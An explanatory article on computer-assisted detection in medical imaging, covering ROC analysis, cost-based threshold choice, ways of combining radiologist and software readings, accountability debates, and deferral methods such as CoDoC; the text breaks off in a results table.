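# Computer-assisted detection in medicine: dividing the work between doctor and machine, and learning how clinicians weigh errors

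## How detection aids and their errors work

Computer-assisted detection (CADe) is software that searches medical images or records for signs of disease and marks the places, or the patients, that a clinician should examine more closely. Radiologists use it on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), chest X-rays, and CT scans of the lungs and colon, where signs of disease are small and easy to miss. US regulators approved the first commercial system, for mammograms, in 1998. The word *reader* covers both the clinician and the program, since both examine an image and classify it as suspicious or not. Either reader can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and changing the software's settings mostly reduces one of these errors while increasing the other.

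### From image to mark

In its guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, asks manufacturers to describe their software stage by stage, and these stages give a fair picture of how the systems work. In the first stage, processing, the software filters out noise, traces the outline of the organ, and brings images from different scanners onto a common scale. It then computes *features*, which are numbers that describe a region, such as its size or shape, sometimes along with facts about the patient such as age. A *classifier* combines the features into a score. It can be as simple as a cut-off on one measurement or as complex as a neural network. In recent systems, the network usually learns its features from labelled images, so nobody has to design them by hand. Finally, the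 software compares each score with a threshold and marks only the regions above it on the screen.

Everything before that last step ranks regions by how suspicious they look, and the threshold sets how far down the ranking the clinician sees. Chakraborty's online chapter *CAD optimal operating point* works through an example based on mammography data and arrives at a threshold where the marks cover about 68% of the lesions, with 0.28 false marks per view. A standard mammogram has four views, so that is a little over one false mark per patient, and most patients have no cancer.

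A false mark is much less serious than a false alarm about a patient, because the radiologist may dismiss it in seconds. Counting marks requires a rule for what counts as a hit. The rule might require the centre of the mark to fall inside the lesion, or the mark and the lesion to overlap by some minimum share, and the FDA warns that measured performance is likely to depend on the rule. When results are counted by patient, a reader who overlooks the real lesion and points to a harmless shadow elsewhere in the same image still gets credit for a correct "positive", as Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976) pointed out in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*.

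### Detecting, characterising and triaging

CADe in the strict sense only directs attention. Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) also characterises the finding. It may estimate how likely disease is, identify its type or stage, or recommend a treatment. For example, a program that marks nodules on a lung CT is CADe. If it also prints a probability of malignancy beside each nodule, it is CADx, according to the FDA's guidance.

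Triage software runs before the clinician reads anything. Some products only reorder the queue, so that a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage comes up first. The FDA's guidance applies the term to software that reduces or removes part of the clinician's work, such as a prescreening program that identifies normal MRI scans so that no clinician has to interpret them.

The consequences of a miss depend on the type of program. If a CADe program fails to mark a tumour, a radiologist who still reads the whole image has, in principle, the same chance of finding it as without the program. But if a triage program clears the scan as normal, nobody looks at it again.

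### Two errors, and why accuracy hides them

A *missed case* (false negative) is a patient with the disease whom the reader does not flag, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is a patient without it whom the reader flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the reader does not flag. At a sensitivity of 80%, the reader misses one in five patients with the disease. *Prevalence*, the share of examined patients who have the disease, is not part of either rate, but it determines how many people each error affects.

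Accuracy, the share of cases that the reader gets right, is a poor summary of performance. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives the standard reason: if 5% of patients have a disease, a physician who calls everyone healthy without looking is right 95% of the time. Accuracy also treats the two errors as interchangeable. Metz imagines two tests on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of whom are ill. One test finds 140 of the 200 and raises 100 false alarms, while the other finds only 80 and raises 40. Both are right in 1,040 cases, or 87%. Which test is better depends on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm, which accuracy does not measure.

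### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

The scores of diseased and healthy patients overlap because some healthy breasts look suspicious and some tumours look like ordinary tissue, so no threshold separates the two groups without error. Lowering the threshold flags more of the diseased patients, but also more of the healthy patients whose scores lie in the same range. Raising it flags fewer of both.

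Human readers have thresholds too, though they may never put a number on them. To expose them, researchers ask the reader to rate each image from 1 (definitely or almost definitely negative) to 5 (definitely or almost definitely positive) and then count the same ratings several times, with a different cut-off each time. Metz illustrates the method with simulated ratings of 50 diseased and 60 healthy cases:

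| Ratings counted as positive | Diseased cases flagged (sensitivity) | Healthy cases flagged (1 − specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 44% | 2% |
| 4 and 5 | 68% | 5% |
| 3 to 5 | 78% | 18% |
| 2 to 5 | 90% | 50% |

The reader's ability to see disease is the same in every row; only the cut-off changes. Each step down the table adds more false alarms per point of sensitivity gained. The step from the first row to the second raises sensitivity by 24 points and the false-alarm rate by about 3, while the last step raises sensitivity by 12 points and the false-alarm rate by 32.

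Plotting the middle column against the right-hand one gives the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which engineers first developed for radar. The curve starts in the lower left corner, where the reader flags nobody, and ends in the upper right, where the reader flags everybody. Each point on it is an *operating point*, the pair of sensitivity and specificity that one threshold produces. The area under the curve is the share of correct answers a reader would give if shown pairs of images, one diseased and one healthy, and asked to pick the diseased one in each pair.

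A better reader has a higher ROC curve, while changing the threshold only moves a reader to a different point on the same curve. A study that reports both more cancers found and more false alarms may therefore reflect only a lower threshold. Comparing curves can show that one system separates the sick from the healthy better than another, but a curve alone cannot show which threshold to use.

### Where the threshold should sit

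The choice of a point needs a view of how bad each error is. Suppose that a patient's score translates into a probability p that the disease is present. There are four possible outcomes, each with a cost in the broad sense (harm, worry, money): a true positive (C_TP), a false positive (C_FP), a true negative (C_TN) and a false negative (C_FN). Flagging the patient has an expected cost of p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP. Not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

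p × (C_FN − C_TP) > (1 − p) × (C_FP − C_TN).

The rule depends only on differences between outcomes, so it measures the harm of each error relative to the correct decision for the same patient. A woman whose cancer is found still goes through surgery and fear, so the harm of missing it is only how much worse off she is than if it had been found. Likewise, the harm of a false alarm is how much worse off a healthy woman is than if she had been given the all-clear.

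Now let the *cost ratio* R be the first bracket divided by the second, which is the number of false alarms judged as bad as one missed case. The condition becomes p × R > 1 − p, and so the threshold is

p* = 1/(1 + R).

If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm (R = 1), the reader should flag anyone more likely than not to have the disease. If it is nine times as bad (R = 9), the threshold drops to 10%, and at R = 99 it drops to 1%. Clinicians usually see a missed case as the worse error, though *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) observes that perspective matters. A reader may therefore be right to call back a patient who is very probably healthy.

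The formula comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who worked it out in 1975 for the decision whether to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the gain from treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm from treating one who does not. B/H is R under another name. (Vocabulary varies a good deal here. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* Program (2005) notes that some authors write of the benefit of a true positive where others write of the burden of a false negative.)

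The better-known paper, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a further test, which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks. Screening mostly involves the lower threshold. A flag on a mammogram leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, so the harm of a false alarm comes from that work-up and the worry that goes with it, and is much less than the harm of needless cancer treatment.

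The rule requires *calibration*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the disease is present. Among patients with a score of 2%, for example, about two in a hundred should have it. A classifier can rank patients very well without being calibrated, and even a calibrated score needs correcting if prevalence changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the definition of the disease must not already include the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, or the calculation counts that outcome twice. Cancer confirmed under the microscope meets this condition when the outcome is death, but a recurrent blood clot does not, because the diagnosis and the bad outcome are the same event. Simply adding up harms also assumes that the risks are small, since, as Metz and colleagues note, a person can die only once.

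### The best point on the ROC curve

A designer may have no calibrated probability to hand, only an ROC curve measured on test cases. The same reasoning then picks out a point on the curve. Lowering the threshold a little raises sensitivity by a small amount and the false alarm rate by another. Per person screened, the first change saves prevalence × R × (the rise in sensitivity), and the second costs (1 − prevalence) × (the rise in the false alarm rate). It pays to keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, and that happens where the slope of the curve is

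((1 − prevalence)/prevalence) × (1/R).

The usual reference for this result is Metz's *Basic principles of ROC analysis* (1978), though Metz, Starr and Lusted had already derived it from average costs in a 1976 paper. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that the same point has the highest net benefit, a measure used to compare prediction models.

An ROC curve is steep at the lower left and flattens towards the upper right. When a disease is rare or R is small, the required slope is high, so the best operating point is at the strict end of the curve. It moves up and to the right when the disease is common or a miss is very harmful. The probability threshold p* depends only on R, but the operating point also depends on prevalence. Two hospitals with the same software and the same values can therefore be right to operate at different sensitivities if disease prevalence differs between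 them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 people, 60 have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. The software has two settings. Setting A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. Setting B has a lower threshold, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 6 |
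| False alarms | about 298 | about 795 |
| Share of flagged people who have cancer | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 16 |

B finds six more cancers than A but raises about 497 more false alarms, or roughly 83 for each extra cancer. So B is better only if R, the number of false alarms judged as bad as one missed cancer, is more than about 83. At R = 50, A is better because its errors total 12 × 50 + 298 = 898 false-alarm units, against 1,095 for B. At R = 100, B is better, with 1,395 against 1,498 for A.

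The two formulas give the same answer. An R of 83 means a threshold of 1/84, or just under 1.2%. The counts match this: setting B flags 503 people whom setting A does not, and six of them, or 1.2%, have cancer. Preferring B means judging that people with about that chance of cancer should be called back. On the ROC curve, sensitivity rises by 10 points between A and B while the false alarm rate rises by 5, a slope of 2. Under Metz's rule, the slope should be (0.994/0.006)/R, or about 166/R, which equals 2 when R is about 83.

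A person whose R is exactly 83 would be indifferent between A and B, but would do better with a setting in between, if the manufacturer offered one, because the curve is steeper at A than at B. The break-even figure of 83 applies only to this population. If 600 of the 10,000 had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for patients with symptoms, moving from A to B would find 60 more cancers, with 470 more false alarms, and B would be the better setting for anyone with an R above 8.

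Every statistical criterion for choosing a setting implies some value of R. Accuracy sets R at 1, and by that measure flagging nobody is best. It classifies 99.4% of people correctly, compared with 96.9% for setting A and 92% for setting B. Another common method takes the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. This favours B and corresponds to a slope of 1, which at this prevalence means valuing one missed cancer at about 166 false alarms. That value may be defensible, but nobody using the method would have chosen it deliberately. *Diagnostic tests 3*, a statistics note in the *BMJ*, points out that this sum is not necessarily the right target, because the cut-off should reflect the prevalence and how serious each kind of error is.

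The example also leaves out the clinician, who usually reviews the software's marks before a patient is recalled, so the errors that reach patients come from both together. The right threshold for marks therefore depends on which images the clinician reads. If a radiologist reads every image, a lax threshold may do little harm, since a false mark takes only a glance to dismiss. If the software clears some images by itself, its threshold directly determines how many cancers are missed among them.

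Who chooses R matters just as much. Chakraborty reports that designers of detection software set the threshold at each site in consultation with the radiologists there, and lower it if the radiologists are comfortable with more false marks. Metz and colleagues called valuing outcomes an "inescapable responsibility of the physician, the patient, and society", and argued that doctors who make such decisions every day already make these value judgements, whether or not they state them. But those three parties may disagree, and patients disagree among themselves. In the research on blood thinners that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, some patients thought a major bleed as bad as a new clot, while others would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. Treatment becomes worthwhile for the first group when the risk of another clot reaches 5.9%, and for the second when it reaches 0.3%. If opinions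 about missed cancers and false alarms vary as widely, reasonable people would fall on both sides of 83.

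## The case for a doctor reading every case with machine prompts

The most cautious way to use detection software is to have a doctor read the whole of every image and make the decision, with the software only providing prompts. The case for this is that doctors and machines make partly different errors, the doctor knows things about the patient that the image does not show, and one identifiable person is responsible for the decision.

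### Different errors and different knowledge

Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 20 of 100 cancers. The program's prompts are useless if both miss the same 20, but if their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about four of the same cancers. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), human and software errors overlap only partly. Human readers often overlook things because they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar kinds of images or where the answer depends on context.

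In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays*, Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues (2022) measured how often software caught nodules that human readers missed. Eight readers, half of them trainees, examined 247 X-rays and on average missed the nodule in 53 of the roughly 154 images that had one. The software flagged 42% of those misses. It caught more than half of the missed nodules in the second-hardest of five difficulty grades but only about a quarter in the hardest, so some nodules are hard for both the readers and the software to detect.

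A good aid can reduce both kinds of error. The same review describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI assistance, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. A change of threshold alone could not have raised both. But this only compares doctors with and without the aid. To justify having a doctor read every image, doctor and software together must also outperform the software alone. Partial overlap makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

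A doctor can use context that the software may lack. For example, a program that marks a lung nodule may have no record that a surgeon took a biopsy from that spot last month, or that the nodule has looked the same for ten years. The doctor can look this up, and can also notice a broken rib that a nodule detector does not mark. This advantage may shrink if software receives more information. In a letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology (2026) itself lists programs that read a patient's whole record among the most promising new tools.

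### One person who answers for the decision

Someone has to answer to the patient when a cancer is missed. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only assists. Defenders of universal reading add that nobody can fairly answer for a judgement they could not have made themselves, so the person who decides must be able to read the image unaided and be free to overrule the machine.

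The American College of Radiology, the main US society of radiologists, has drafted a law that would require a physician who can interpret the images without AI to validate the software's output before anyone makes a decision about care (*Model Legislative Language*, 2024). Hospitals could not press that physician to change a judgement, and would have to record how often physicians overrule the software. In 2026 the college's Council approved its first practice parameter, a statement of good practice, for imaging AI (American College of Radiology, 2026). The text put to the Council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, also recommends these tools only for physicians who could do the work without them, and leaves liability with those physicians and their practices. In December the college also began accrediting radiology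 facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement for the European Society of Radiology. They read the EU's AI Act as leaving responsibility with the medical staff, and ask that whoever oversees a program be trained in the task it performs. Ghana's association of radiologists has told diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports*. Individual radiologists mostly agree that humans should keep control, but they agree less about who should take the blame for errors. Of 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, 15 stressed human agency and oversight, while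 nine would take full responsibility for AI-related errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

That split exposes a weak point in the argument, because a legislature could make a hospital or a manufacturer answer for a machine's decision. The need for accountability therefore does not by itself require a doctor to read every image. A doctor's signature also does not guarantee a real check. *Beyond Automation* points out that a clinician without the time, knowledge or independence to challenge the output merely confirms it, and Kotter and colleagues worry that heavy workloads will have this effect. Radiologists' societies have an interest in keeping doctors reading images, since their members' jobs depend on it, while hospital managers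 have an interest in replacing them to save money. In April 2026 the head of New York's public hospital system said that it could make large savings by replacing "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026).

Not all the societies oppose autonomous AI permanently. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) once asked the FDA to hold off on it, partly because there were no research-based criteria for showing that such programs work across hospitals, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Better evidence could answer that objection, and in a 2024 joint statement, RSNA and other societies suggested how to assess tools for possible autonomous use. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging is firmer, holding in its guide,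 *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, that AI will never replace physicians, however good it becomes.

### Second, concurrent and interactive reading

In *second reading*, the doctor first reads the image unaided and records a result. The software then shows its marks, and the doctor checks any places not already reported. This corrects oversights, such as a nodule behind a rib that the doctor never looked at. It does little about false alarms, because doctors may add findings after seeing the marks but are strongly discouraged from dropping a finding just because the software didn't mark it. If doctors follow this convention, the number of people flagged can only rise, and some of the extra people will be healthy. Checking the marks also adds time to a complete first reading. Some products limit this extra time by comparing the software's findings with the doctor's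 written report and alerting the doctor only to those the report leaves out.

In *concurrent reading*, the marks are on the screen from the start, so the doctor searches the image once. The thoracic imaging guide cites several studies in which this was faster than second reading but slightly less accurate. A UK lung screening trial indicates the possible gain over unaided reading, although radiographers made the marks, not software. According to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance*, four radiologists' mean sensitivity for nodules rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, and their time per scan fell from 9.1 minutes to 7.2. False detections also rose, from 0.33 to 0.60 per scan.

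Marks shown during the doctor's first reading correct the same oversights as marks shown afterwards, but they can create new errors because the doctor never forms an independent opinion. A false mark may make a harmless shadow look like a finding, and the doctor may search less carefully where there is no mark. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two approaches with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Giving that answer did not lengthen the task, which weakens the usual argument that showing marks early saves time.

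*Interactive use* hides the marks until the doctor asks. In the system that *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes, the doctor clicks on a suspicious spot, and if the software has a mark there, it shows an outline and a score for how likely the spot is to be malignant. This addresses errors of interpretation, where the doctor saw the lesion but judged it harmless. A low score can also lead the doctor to dismiss a false alarm, though it may lead them to dismiss a real cancer too. The system does not correct oversights, because doctors don't click on lesions they haven't noticed. In the experiment, four radiologists on average left 305 of the 546 false marks unopened, which spared them much distraction. They also left unopened six or seven of the 41 correct marks, on lesions they then failed to report.

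### Measuring the doctor and the software together

If a doctor reads everything, the software is worth only what it adds. Let s be the doctor's unaided sensitivity, m the share of the doctor's misses that the software marks, and a the share of those correct marks that the doctor accepts. With second reading, sensitivity becomes

s + (1 − s) × m × a.

The formula does not include the software's own sensitivity. A program that finds 90% of cancers adds nothing if the doctor would have found the same ones, so a program that finds only 60% may add much more if it picks up cancers that doctors overlook. The false-alarm rate likewise rises by the share of healthy patients whom the doctor had cleared but flags after seeing a false mark.

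Even a false mark that the doctor correctly dismisses takes time and attention. Take the earlier hypothetical programme of 10,000 people and 60 cancers, with a doctor who finds 48 unaided and software that makes about 1.1 false marks per patient. If the software marks half of the 12 missed cancers, the doctor must dismiss some 11,000 false marks to get six useful ones. At five seconds each, that is about 15 hours, or two and a half hours for each extra cancer. The time may be worth it, but a doctor who has dismissed a thousand marks in a row may well dismiss the next one too, and then a falls as well. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of RSNA, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down because someone has to work out which detections are true. The American College of Radiology likewise writes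 in its letter that the short-term effect is often more work.

US approval trials began measuring this way early on. *LungCAD* (Rao, Bi and colleagues, 2007) describes the trial behind the FDA's 2006 approval of a Siemens program that marks solid nodules on lung CT. To win approval, a manufacturer had to show that radiologists did better with the program than without it, and that false marks did not make patients' care worse overall. Seventeen general radiologists read 196 scans unaided, rated each nodule, and then rated the program's marks in places they had not already reported. Because lung biopsy is dangerous, the trial counted a nodule as real if at least three of five expert chest radiologists agreed.

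All 17 radiologists improved, and their average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.780 to 0.828. On average, the program led a radiologist to recommend needed follow-up for a missed nodule in 24.8 patients and needless follow-up in 12. (A patient with both changes counted as a gain.) With about two gains per harm, almost anyone would accept the aid, since it is worthwhile once R exceeds about 0.5. But these patients came to hospital with suspected nodules, and 92% of them had one. In a screening population, the program would have fewer nodules to find and could send more healthy people for needless follow-up. The trial measured nodules found, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the real goal is to catch lung cancer early.

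Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues compared two ways of limiting the burden of false flags. In both, the software checked each X-ray after the reader had finished. In the "automated" mode, every flag went back to the reader. In the "assisted" mode, a remote radiologist first removed the flags that looked wrong. Despite the names, a doctor made the final decision in both modes.

| | Readers alone | Automated | Assisted |
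|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 66% | 80% | 78% |
| Specificity | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Nodules missed, on average | 53 | 30 | 33 |
| Malignant nodules missed | 32 | 19 | 20 |

The remote radiologist recovered seven of the ten lost points of specificity and gave up only two points of sensitivity. The value of that tradeoff depends on prevalence. In the test images, more than half of which had a nodule, the automated mode found three more nodules than the assisted mode but raised six or seven more false alarms. But Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues put the share of ordinary chest X-rays with a solitary nodule at 0.1–0.2%. Even at 0.2%, the automated mode would raise about 1,700 extra false alarms for each extra nodule it found if the rates stayed the same. The assisted mode would then be the better choice for almost anyone, if the hospital has a radiologist available.

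These numbers come from 2022 software, and several of the study's authors worked for its manufacturer. They were calculated as if the reader accepted every flag passed on, right or wrong, because nobody went back to ask the readers. Both the gain in sensitivity and the loss of specificity on these images are therefore upper limits. Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues say that 60–90% of radiologists' errors are oversights, which a flag should correct. If readers accepted that share of the correct flags, sensitivity in the automated mode would be between about 74% and 79%.

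### When doctors dismiss correct marks

The most damaging objection to machine prompts is that *a*, the share of correct marks that doctors accept, may be low. The mammography paper on interactive use cites several studies in which radiologists failed to act on many significant lesions that the software had marked. Its explanation is that many misses are errors of judgement. The doctor has already looked at the spot and thought it harmless, and a bare mark gives no reason to think again, especially when most marks are false. Radiologists have long disputed the value of the early mammography aids, which worked this way.

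Defenders reply that the display is at fault. If the software shows how suspicious it rates a lesion, and only when the doctor is already considering that lesion, the doctor can weigh that rating in making a decision. In a test of this approach, four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some training read 120 mammograms, 40 of which had a cancer that Dutch screening had missed. At false-alarm rates below 10%, the readers located an average of 25.1% of the cancers without the aid and 34.8% with it, in almost the same time. An earlier experiment of similar design, with ordinary prompts, had found no significant gain.

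Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, however, who went from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists went from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the aid. The researchers also averaged each reader's unaided score for a finding with the software's score. For the radiologists, this gave 32.7%, more than they achieved when they could consult the software themselves. Four radiologists are too few for a firm conclusion, and they had practised on 30 cases at most, so more experience might close the gap. If it does not, the result is evidence against letting the doctor make the final decision on every case, because a fixed formula made better use of the software's scores than the radiologists did.

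## The case for splitting cases between doctor and machine

If radiologists use a program's scores less well than a fixed formula does, a hospital could stop asking them to combine those scores with their own readings. It could send some images to the doctor and others to the software, so that nobody has to decide how far to trust the software on a particular image. The best-known argument for this is an editorial that Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol published in *Radiology* in July 2025.

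### Three ways to separate the roles

Rajpurkar and Topol begin their editorial with the disappointing results of using software to assist radiologists. Radiologists sometimes accept the software's output when it is wrong (*automation bias*) and sometimes dismiss it when it is right (*automation neglect*, which Agarwal and colleagues observed in experiments). "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In the editorial, he and Topol propose three arrangements to avoid both errors.

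In the *AI-first* model, software first does work such as gathering the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the *doctor-first* model, the radiologist reads the image first, and the software then writes up the findings and suggests follow-up. In the *case allocation* model, the software handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation.

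Of the three models, only case allocation leaves the decision about some patients to the machine. The other two divide the work within each case, where the roles of doctor and machine can easily overlap. For example, according to its maker, Aidoc (2026), the program First Read drafts the text of a chest X-ray report for a clinician to approve. The software goes first, but the clinician must still decide whether to believe its findings, which is the problem that separate roles were supposed to remove.

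The editorial makes an argument that Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), he concedes that the evidence on biases comes from fairly narrow tools, and that programs able to assess a whole scan might work much better alongside a doctor.

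### Sharing out a screening programme

European breast screening can divide the work in more ways, because two readers normally examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The smallest change replaces one of the two readers with software, which the UK's EDITH trial is testing. This roughly halves the human reading, and a doctor still sees every image. The software's risk score can also determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In Sweden's MASAI trial, most mammograms went to one radiologist and those with the highest scores went to two. A bolder option lets the software clear the lowest-risk images without a human reading them. In the most extreme option, the software reads every image alone and decides whom to recall.

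Curtis Langlotz tells Orenstein that AI may work best without oversight on screening images that are almost certainly normal. Nina Kottler, a radiologist at the US company Radiology Partners, thinks patients do not want fully autonomous care, but she says clearing images is the safer task because a negative result is very likely to be right when few patients have a disease.

That is true, but it makes the software look better than it is. In the earlier hypothetical programme of 10,000 people with 60 cancers, setting A leaves 9,654 people unflagged, and 12 of them have cancer. So 99.88% of its negatives are right, but calling everybody healthy would be right 99.4% of the time. Whether 12 missed cancers is few enough depends on how many of them a doctor would find in the same images, and on what it would take to find them.

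### Deferral as a calculation

*Deferral* is a rule by which the machine decides some cases and passes the others to a human. A sensible rule gives each case to whichever party has the lower expected cost. Let one false alarm be the unit of cost, so that a missed case costs R. Let p be the patient's risk of disease according to the software, s the doctor's sensitivity, c the doctor's specificity, and t the cost of the doctor's time for one reading. The expected costs are then:

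- clearing the patient without a reading: p × R
- a human reading: p × (1 − s) × R + (1 − p) × (1 − c) + t
- recalling the patient without a reading: 1 − p

This example uses R = 83, the break-even figure from the earlier example, and a doctor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% at every level of risk. For a patient with a risk of 0.05%, the expected harm of clearing, measured in false alarms, is 0.0005 × 83, or about 0.042. The expected harm of a reading is 0.008 from missed cancers and 0.030 from false alarms, or 0.038 in total, plus the doctor's time. The reading is worthwhile only if one false alarm is worse than the time the doctor spends on about 310 readings. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected harm is about 0.42 for clearing and only about 0.11 plus time for a reading, so the doctor should read the image for any plausible value of that time.

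Setting the costs equal gives two thresholds. The software should clear a patient whose risk is below

(1 − c + t) / (s × R + 1 − c)

and recall a patient, without waiting for a doctor, whose risk is above

(c − t) / ((1 − s) × R + c).

The second threshold exists because this doctor misses one cancer in five. At a high enough risk, the doctor does more harm by wrongly reassuring patients than good by weeding out false alarms. If one false alarm costs as much as 100 readings (t = 0.01), the thresholds are:

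| R | Clear without a reading below | Recall without a reading above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 83 | 0.06% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 0.025% | 2.3% |

A patient with a 0.1% risk sees a doctor if R is 83 but not if R is 20. Two people can therefore agree on how accurate the doctor and the software are and still disagree about which cases need a doctor. The table also shows why software should not clear everyone it fails to flag. People left unflagged at setting A have an average risk of 0.12%, twice the clearing threshold at R = 83.

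Suppose the software picks out 5,000 people with an average cancer risk of 0.03%, so one or two of them have cancer. A doctor reading all 5,000 images would on average find 1.2 cancers and raise 150 false alarms, or 125 for each cancer found. Letting the software clear the whole group is therefore better at R = 83, even ignoring the doctor's time, but worse at R = 200, even counting that time at t = 0.01.

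The assumption that the doctor performs equally well at every risk level is doubtful. Cancers in images that the software scores as very low risk are probably faint. If the doctor found only 40% of them, the clearing threshold at R = 83 would double from 0.06% to 0.12%. But doctors probably raise fewer false alarms on images that look clean, and a false-alarm rate of 1% there would instead halve the threshold to 0.03%. Calibration is also hard to check at such low risks, because only five in 10,000 people with a risk of 0.05% have cancer.

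### Learning when to defer

Researchers can estimate the doctor's performance from past cases instead of assuming it. The older method, *rejection learning*, trained a program to hand over cases when its confidence was low, with a fixed penalty for each one. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that whoever receives the case may do even worse. They imagined a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would hand these to a doctor, but if the doctor is worse still, the program should decide despite its low confidence. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, replaces the fixed penalty with the human's expected error on that case. The two methods are equivalent if the human does equally well on every case.

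Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train the program and the routing rule together. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and reward the model for choosing it on training cases that the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the method learns the most accurate rule, which is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the program. Joint training also lets a small model concentrate on the cases that the human gets wrong.

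But a rule that gives each case to the doctor or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right, sets R at 1. If we use the doctor from the example and ignore time, this rule would clear everyone with a risk below 3.6%, about 80 times the threshold for R = 83. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows other losses, including a penalty for asking the doctor, but their analysis concentrates on accuracy, as does much later work.

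*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a language model that classifies written medical reports and passes the uncertain ones to a human, along with reasons for and against the diagnosis. The hospital can choose how many cases to pass based on its capacity and how much risk it will accept. A related problem is that the system measures uncertainty as distance from a probability of 50%, so a patient at 50% goes to the human before a patient at 2%. But at R = 83, the threshold for flagging is 1.2%, so the decision is much closer for the patient at 2%.

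Splitting cases well between doctor and machine requires data on where each of them errs. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers rules that use only the probabilities each party states. It proves that any such rule guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the weaker party in every setting must essentially always follow the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. A split that is more accurate than either party alone therefore has to rely on something particular to the doctors, patients and software involved, and it may stop working when they change.

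### CoDoC

The most thorough early test in medical imaging was CoDoC, a deferral system from Google designed to work with any existing program (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*). For each past case, it learns from the program's score, the doctor's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It then estimates whether the program or the doctor does better at each score, smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores because so few cases are positive. Usually, the program decides at very low and very high scores and the doctor decides in between, as *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes. The cost calculation gives the same pattern. A hospital can include its view of R through a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets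 the weight of sensitivity against specificity.

The UK test used records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months of screening. When CoDoC deferred, the test used the decision from the usual process of two readers and arbitration.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading alone | 67.6% | 96.1% |
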